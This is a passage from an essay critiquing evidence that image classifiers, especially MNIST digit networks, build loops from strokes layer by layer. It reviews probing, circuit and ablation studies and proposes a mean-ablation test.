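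Although each unit in the first convolution has a small receptive field, a probe on the first pooled layer has access to all 2,304 activations, which together cover the whole image. It can therefore combine evidence from the top, bottom and sides of a 0. Finding that loops become decodable only after the second convolution does not show that the small fields of the first were the reason.

### Too few layers for an order

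The fewer layers a network has, the more easily the expected order turns up by chance. Take three concepts, a stroke, a crossing and a loop, and suppose that each has its onset in a randomly chosen layer, with every layer equally likely. The common account might mean that the three onsets come in strict order, each in a later layer than the one before. Or it might mean only that no simpler concept has a later onset than a more compound one, so that ties are allowed. With $L$ layers, the chances of these two outcomes are

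$$\frac{\binom{L}{3}}{L^3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\binom{L+2}{3}}{L^3}$$

| Layers probed | Strict order by chance | Order with ties by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 37% |
| 4 | 6% | 31% |
| 16 | 14% | 20% |

Three concepts can't fall in strict order across two layers, and the looser order, which allows ties, would appear half the time even if depth had nothing to do with complexity. With three layers, only one of the 27 possible arrangements is in strict order. Finding it would be fairly informative, but a network could easily build loops from strokes without it. Filters of 5 by 5 pixels can detect short strokes and crossings in the same layer, so a real hierarchy would probably produce a tie.

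For comparison, the circuits in InceptionV1 that lead from edges to full curve detectors run through five layers. Dankworth and colleagues did use a deeper network for digits, VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. They probed at most three of them, which is enough for their purpose but puts the study in the second row of the table. Probing every layer of a deep network trained on digits would take little compute and would remove this limit.

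### A task that hardly needs depth

Using a deeper network raises a different problem, because MNIST digits can be classified well without many layers. LeCun and colleagues report that a linear classifier on raw pixels gets 88 per cent of the test digits right, and a network with a single hidden layer of 300 units gets about 95 per cent. The deeper networks that Dankworth and colleagues trained had similar F1 scores, where 1 means no mistakes. LeNet-5 scored 0.988, ResNet-8 scored 0.986 and VGG-16, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, scored 0.992. The vision transformer scored lower, at 0.916.

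A network with a single hidden layer cannot first detect strokes and then assemble them into loops, as the common account describes, because its hidden units take input directly from the pixels. If such a network recognises 95 per cent of digits, then assembling loops from strokes adds at most five percentage points of accuracy on this task. It may add less, since convolutional networks have other advantages, such as tolerance to small shifts.

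Template matching can account for much of the rest. In LeCun and colleagues' comparison, a program with no layers was also right 95 per cent of the time. It compared each new digit with the training images pixel by pixel and took the label of the closest ones. This works because two people's 9s overlap well once they are centred and scaled to the same size. A trained network may do something similar, with units that match large pieces of a typical 9, loop and tail together. A probe for loops would score well on such a network, although nothing in it corresponds to a loop.

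Results on digit classifiers are hard to extend to photographs, whichever view they favor. If loops could be decoded as early as strokes, a supporter of the compositional view could reply that classifying digits never required the network to build loops from strokes. Photographs might require the network to build compound concepts, because objects in them vary in position, size and background. If the loop score instead rose with depth, the cause could be that digits form tighter clusters in deeper layers, which could happen in a network that matches templates.

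Crabbé and van der Schaar also tried their method on a harder task, retraining Inception V3 to identify 200 species of birds and probing it for 112 attributes, such as wing colour and belly pattern. At two of the earlier layers they tested, the probes for some attributes did no better than chance by the permutation test. In the layer before the output, the kernel probes averaged 93 per cent. Crabbé and van der Schaar take the failures as a sign that harder concepts need deeper networks. An attribute such as "brown belly" combines a colour with a part of the body, so this result fits the compositional view better than anything in the digit experiments. But they chose attributes that go with particular species, so, as in the digit experiments, a probe near the output can score well by recognising the class.

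## Whether an order of appearance shows that parts are combined

Suppose an experimenter has good labels, a deep enough digit network and an onset rule chosen in advance, and finds that strokes are decodable from layer 1 but loops only from layer 2. It still wouldn't follow that the network computes loops from strokes. Layer 2 receives everything in layer 1, including whatever the stroke probe ignored. Simplifying a little, a loop unit in layer 2 adds up two groups of inputs,

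$$\text{loop} = u \cdot s + v \cdot c$$

where $s$ holds the activations that track strokes and $c$ holds all the others. The network builds loops from strokes only if the weights $u$ matter, and the order in which two probes succeed carries no information about $u$.

In an extreme case, layer 1 has a few stroke filters as well as the ten corner filters that count holes, and the loop unit in layer 2 adds up the corner maps with $u = 0$. A probe fitted to a few hundred images may well miss the balanced weights needed to detect loops in layer 1, but in layer 2 it can detect them from one strong unit. Strokes would then appear before loops. Yet deleting every stroke filter would not change the loop unit's value for any image, because the network computes strokes and loops separately from the pixels.

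### Duede's argument

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a more general objection. A deep network is a chain of functions,

$$\hat f(x) = \vartheta_l(\dots \vartheta_2(\vartheta_1(x)))$$

in which each layer $\vartheta_k$ transforms the output of the one before. Duede, a philosopher, argues that composing functions in this way is not the same as composing meanings. On the linguistic definition that *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) quotes, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on the syntax that joins them. Functions can compose without any of the steps having a meaning. Take a digit classifier and put two steps in front of it, one that shuffles the 784 pixels into a fixed random order and one that puts them back. The new network composes more functions than the old one, but nobody would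 call anything in the shuffled picture a part of a digit.

Duede separates two senses of "represent". In the sense common in neuroscience and AI, an activation pattern represents something if it has identifiable effects on behaviour, and he grants that networks represent in this sense. In the other sense, a model represents its target when its components stand for aspects of the target, as the pieces of a scale model stand for the pieces of a bridge. A network's inputs and outputs do stand for things in the world, but he argues that people assume the same of the hidden layers without establishing it. The assumption has spread beyond vision. He cites a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Its developers saw elements grouped by chemical type in the first layer and interactions between elements in later ones. They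 explained this by saying that the network, like an image classifier, learns more complex features layer by layer.

Duede then attacks three arguments for the common account. The first is that early neurons in the visual cortex detect edges and later ones detect combinations of edges, so convolutional networks presumably do the same, since they have similar layers and are good at vision. Duede compares this argument to claiming that aeroplanes can fly because birds also have wings. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Stinson, he notes that the cortex sends roughly ten times as much information backwards as forwards, and a deep network has nothing comparable.

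Saliency maps highlight the regions of an image that most affect a network's answer. Even if the map for an eagle highlights the beak, the eyes and the white head, too many other explanations fit the map to conclude that the network assembles an eagle from these parts. Networks often rely on accidental cues, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs, and inactive units may matter as much as active ones. Pixel changes that no person would notice can also make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

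The formal argument comes closest to an inference from order. It treats a network's layers as levels of organisation, like cells, tissues and organs, where each level is made up of the one below. But layers are successive stages of a calculation. If a layer represents something simply because it transforms what came before, then layer 3 represents layer 2, and showing that it represents a piece of the digit takes a further argument. Duede considers the reply that content passes along the chain, as when a photograph of a painting of an orchard preserves most of what the painting shows. He answers that information isn't reliably stable in deep networks, as shown by imperceptible changes to the input that flip the output, so a chain of functions can lose meaning.

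These points work well against arguing from order alone. But Duede concludes that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false, and his three targets do not include evidence from tracing weights. His point about imperceptible changes is also weaker than he needs, because a circle detector may still take its input from curve detectors even if a tiny change in the pixels can fool it.

### Evidence from weights and interventions

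According to *Break It Down* (2023), a system is compositional if it implements a set of discrete constituent functions with some degree of modularity. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a representation as compositional if it can be redescribed as a simple function of symbol sequences with recombinable parts. That definition applies to a single layer's activations, so it doesn't cover how one layer feeds the next. The modularity criterion is more useful here because one can test it by removing a constituent and checking whether what depends on it fails while the rest still works.

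The InceptionV1 circuits meet part of Duede's challenge, since Olah and colleagues could follow the weights from curve detectors to circle detectors. In terms of the equation above, they found a large $u$. Later studies add interventions:

- *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) ablates groups of connected neurons in ResNets. The class score fell by 8.67 percentage points, against 1.74 for the same number of neurons outside the circuits and 2.35 for random ones.
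- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reads links between concepts in vision transformers from weights. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, it replaces the ten most strongly linked upstream concepts with their average values. Accuracy dropped significantly in all three models, with randomly selected concepts as the baseline.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that suppressed features for the planet Mars and switched on features for Earth. The later features and the final output changed to Earth-related concepts.

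The first two studies measure the network's final classification. They show that upstream concepts affect it, but a concept can do so without being part of an intermediate concept. The Mars experiment tracks later features, so it comes closer to answering the question about loops. However, it is a single example from a model that also processes language, and it swaps one whole object for another rather than swapping an object's parts.

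### Which strokes belong to which loop

A network that computes loops from strokes may still lack a hierarchy of parts in the everyday sense. Greff and colleagues (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguish the feature hierarchy typical of neural networks from a part-whole hierarchy, in which the parts are themselves objects. For example, a house has a roof and walls, and the walls have windows and a door. A system that represents a part-whole hierarchy has to separate each part from the rest of the input as it processes it, and it can reuse the same "is part of" relation for any pair of objects.

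The digit 8 shows the difference between a feature hierarchy and a part-whole hierarchy. In a feature hierarchy, a loop detector fires at two positions because the arcs around each position are in the right places. The relation between arcs and loops exists only in fixed weights. No activation represents that a particular arc belongs to the upper loop, and the strokes where the two loops meet contribute to both. A system with a part-whole hierarchy could list the strokes of the upper loop and apply the same relation to the loops of a new shape.

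An image may also divide into parts in more than one way. Greff and colleagues mention a page of text, which can be divided into lines or into sentences, and neither kind of part nests inside the other. An 8 can be described as two stacked rings or as one continuous pen line that crosses itself. Asking whether a network has found "the" parts of an 8 assumes that one of these descriptions is the right one.

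Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, give a formal definition that concerns regions of an image. Let $X$ be an image, $m$ a mask that is 1 on some part of it and 0 elsewhere, $\phi$ the function from images to a layer's activation maps, and $p(m)$ the mask shrunk to the size of those maps. The layer is compositional for that part if

$$\phi(m \cdot X) = p(m) \cdot \phi(X)$$

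One can blank out everything in an image except a part and run the network, or run the network on the whole image and keep only a layer's activations where the part is. If the two results agree, the layer represents the part in the same way whatever surrounds it.

Exact agreement fails even for simple filters. A filter with weights −1, 2, −1, centred on the second pixel of the row 0, 1, 1, 0, gives $-0 + 2 - 1 = 1$, but it gives 2 if the third pixel is masked out. Stone and colleagues note that requiring the equation to hold for every mask would force $\phi$ to be the identity map, which leaves the image as it is. They therefore require it only for chosen parts, such as whole objects, and only approximately. They report that a typical convolutional network lacks the property. In VGG, placing a cup near an aeroplane greatly changed the activations in the aeroplane's region.

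To teach a network this property, they trained it on full images and on masked copies, and penalized the difference between the two sides of the equation. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, its average precision was 0.660, compared with 0.389 for the best ordinary network. On MNIST digits in front of cluttered backgrounds, the gains over a network that had also trained on isolated digits were much smaller, at 2.0 percentage points for single digits and 2.6 for several overlapping ones. Each mask corresponded to a whole object, not to a part such as a stroke or loop.

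This property is independent of whether a network combines simple parts into compound ones. The identity map satisfies the equation exactly but combines no parts, while a network could build loops from strokes and still violate the equation because its loop activations change whenever another digit is nearby. A paper that calls a network "compositional" may mean either that it has this property or that it combines parts.

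### Measuring links between layers

Two recent methods try to measure the links between concepts in different layers directly, without relying on when each concept appears. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, work from images of one class, such as tow trucks. They cut the images into segments by clustering each layer's activations, then cluster the segments from all the images, so that each cluster stands for a concept. Nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. To link a concept in an early layer with one in a later layer, they extend the sensitivity scores of Kim and colleagues. For a segment $x$ that shows the later concept, the link depends on

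$$S(x) = -\nabla \lVert f(h(x)) - q \rVert \cdot v$$

where $h(x)$ is the earlier layer's activations, $f$ the stretch of network between the two layers, $q$ the centre of the later concept's cluster and $v$ the concept activation vector of the earlier concept. A positive value means that a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later layer closer to the later concept. (The published formula has no minus sign, but the explanation that goes with it needs one.) The weight of the link is the share of segments with a positive value.

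In VGG16, they found that concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt in layer 8 fed a concept for "wheel on the road" in layer 9. In the first two layers, oriented patterns and the colour brown fed a pattern that combined orientation with colour. When they analysed every layer of three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, 30 to 40 per cent of the way through, then fell to about two by the last layer, typically the object and its background.

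These examples look like what the compositional view predicts, but the method builds in some of the pattern. It takes the segments at each layer from inside the segments of the layer above, so early concepts cover small pieces of later ones by construction. The weight also depends only on signs, so a tiny but consistent influence gets the same maximum weight as a large one. Kowal and colleagues checked their concepts by suppressing them, which lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random directions did. They checked the links by showing that concepts with strong paths to the output also produced high class scores. They didn't suppress wheels in layer 8 and measure the effect on "wheel on the road" in layer 9.

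Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, come closer to the digit question. They trained a three-layer convolutional network to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, and labelled the images with 21 concepts at three levels: strokes, local structures such as cornered shapes, and the ten digits. For each filter, a visualisation tool produces an image of the pattern the filter has learned. Mu and colleagues blend this image with the input and run the network. An attention module then distributes weights across the 21 concepts according to how relevant each one is.

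They then take a filter in one layer and a filter in the next, and rank the input images by the first filter's attention to concept A and the second filter's attention to concept B. Spearman's coefficient compares the rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of images. If the absolute value of $\rho$ passes a threshold, they say that concept A flows to concept B. For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" flowed to "cornered shape", which flowed to "digit 7". Flows between the first two layers mostly linked strokes and local structures, while flows into the third layer increasingly involved digits.

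A correlation of this kind can't distinguish a concept built from another from two concepts that share a cause, and an order of appearance has the same weakness. A 7 has both a corner and a vertical stroke, so attention to both will tend to rise on the same images even if the network doesn't use one to detect the other. Taking the absolute value also counts negative correlations as flow. Each filter's attention scores add up to one, so when attention to one concept rises, attention to others has to fall. Five images ranked in exactly opposite orders for two concepts have $\sum d_i^2 = 40$ and $\rho = -1$, which counts as the strongest possible flow. Mu and colleagues also found that the most common connections had flows in both directions, from simple to complex and from complex to simple. They suggest that these help the network refine features, but concepts that merely occur together would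 produce the same result.

Their pruning experiment is better evidence because it changes the network. They deleted the weights between filters that had a flow between them, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance, once they had removed nearly 30 per cent of connections. After they removed nearly 95 per cent of the connections without a flow, accuracy was still around 60 per cent. So the connections with a flow do matter for classifying an image as "even" or "odd", but the experiment didn't test whether cutting the connections from strokes damaged the representation of cornered shapes.

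In a second experiment, on animal photographs, pruning reduced accuracy to 40 per cent. The two classes split 6 to 4, so a damaged network that always gave the rarer answer would score exactly 40 per cent. Mu and colleagues instead read the result as a sign of disrupted semantic structure, because it is worse than chance.

### One layer more or fewer

Whether a network combines parts may depend on its shape. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, studied small fully connected networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Their reference cases came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Picbreeder's networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple have sparse wiring and recognisable features. Networks that learn the same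 pictures through ordinary training have tangled features.

Do and colleagues pruned trained networks by removing units whose activation maps nearly duplicated those of other units, then trained the remaining units further. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its features became cleaner and more symmetrical. To score a network, they changed one weight at a time, had a vision-language model compare the new picture with the original, and calculated the share of weights that passed. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three established methods scored zero on all three pictures.

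They then varied the depth by up to three layers either way and kept everything else fixed. Each picture's score peaked at one depth and dropped on both sides, and the best depth differed between pictures. The best depth for the skull was 12 layers, and they report that the compositional structure disappeared completely with 11 or 13.

That result is striking, but it bears only loosely on digit classifiers. These networks don't label images, and the score measures whether a picture withstands changes to single weights, not whether later features are built from earlier ones. The scoring is also unclear, because the text counts a weight as compositional if the changed picture still shows the same thing, while the printed prompt defines "yes" as a meaningful change.

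The theory offered to explain the peak also has a problem. Do and colleagues bound the share of well-fitting networks that are compositional, and argue that this share approaches 1 at the ideal size, so training has no other solution to find. But in their table, the bound at that size is 0.0026 for a target with three parts. In their simulations on a toy task with three stripe patterns, the best width matched the prediction, but the best depth was a range of two to four layers. If the depth effect carries over to classifiers, a finding about loops in a three-layer network might not hold in a four-layer one, so an experimenter should test several depths.

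### The missing test for digits

None of the digit studies has removed the representation of strokes from one layer and then measured the representation of loops in the next. The small network of Crabbé and van der Schaar would be suitable for this test. It has two pooled convolutional layers, layer 1 and layer 2. Layer 1 has 16 maps of 12 by 12, so 144 positions with 16 activations each.

The experimenter fits stroke probes at single positions, with the label saying whether the 6 by 6 patch of image under that position contains a piece of stroke at a given angle. Four angles give four directions among the 16 maps. Let the columns of $Q$ be four perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space. At every position, the ablation is

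$$h' = h - Q Q^{\top}(h - \bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation at that position over many images. This holds the stroke component at its average instead of setting it to zero, a value that the network may seldom produce. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines mean ablation for the components of language models in the same way. The rest of the network then runs on $h'$, and the experimenter applies a loop probe to layer 2 that was fitted before the ablation. The result isn't guaranteed by algebra, as it was in the scene-depth experiment, because the probe reads a different layer from the one that has lost a direction.

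For comparison, the experimenter repeats the ablation with, say, 100 random sets of directions, using only sets whose removal changes the activations by the same average distance as removing the stroke directions. Four random directions out of 16 remove a quarter of the variance on average, so if the stroke directions carry half of it, removing them would damage almost any probe more than removing four random directions would. If no random set of four matches the stroke directions, the experimenter adds more directions.

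| View | Effect on the loop probe at layer 2 |
|---|---|
| Compositional | Removing strokes lowers the score much more than random removals of equal size |
| Class separation | The loop score falls only as far as the digit clusters loosen, about as much as the scores for other groups of four digits |
| Complexity does not fix the layer | The effect differs between networks, and is no larger than a random removal where loops come from corners or templates |

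To separate the first two predictions, the loops have to be labelled by hand. If the labels are assigned by digit instead, a large fall could simply mean that 9s have moved towards 7s. The third view is the hardest to refute because it allows a large fall in any one network. Large falls in networks of many depths and filter sizes would be evidence against it.

Neither outcome would be conclusive alone. A small fall could mean that the network has another way to detect loops. Mu and colleagues saw little loss when they began to cut connections, which they attribute to redundant backups. A large fall could mean that the ablation removed too much. Short strokes at every position make up nearly the whole drawing, so erasing all information about them would destroy loops under any of the three views. The experimenter should therefore also probe layer 2 to check that it retains something that needs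 little stroke information, such as the total amount of ink.

An insertion experiment to complement the removal would start from a digit without a loop and write into layer 1 the activations of four arcs arranged in a ring, much as the Mars experiment switched on features for Earth. It would then repeat the insertion with opposite arcs swapped. If the loop score at layer 2 rises for the ring but not for the swapped arcs, layer 2 uses the arrangement of the strokes and not just their presence.
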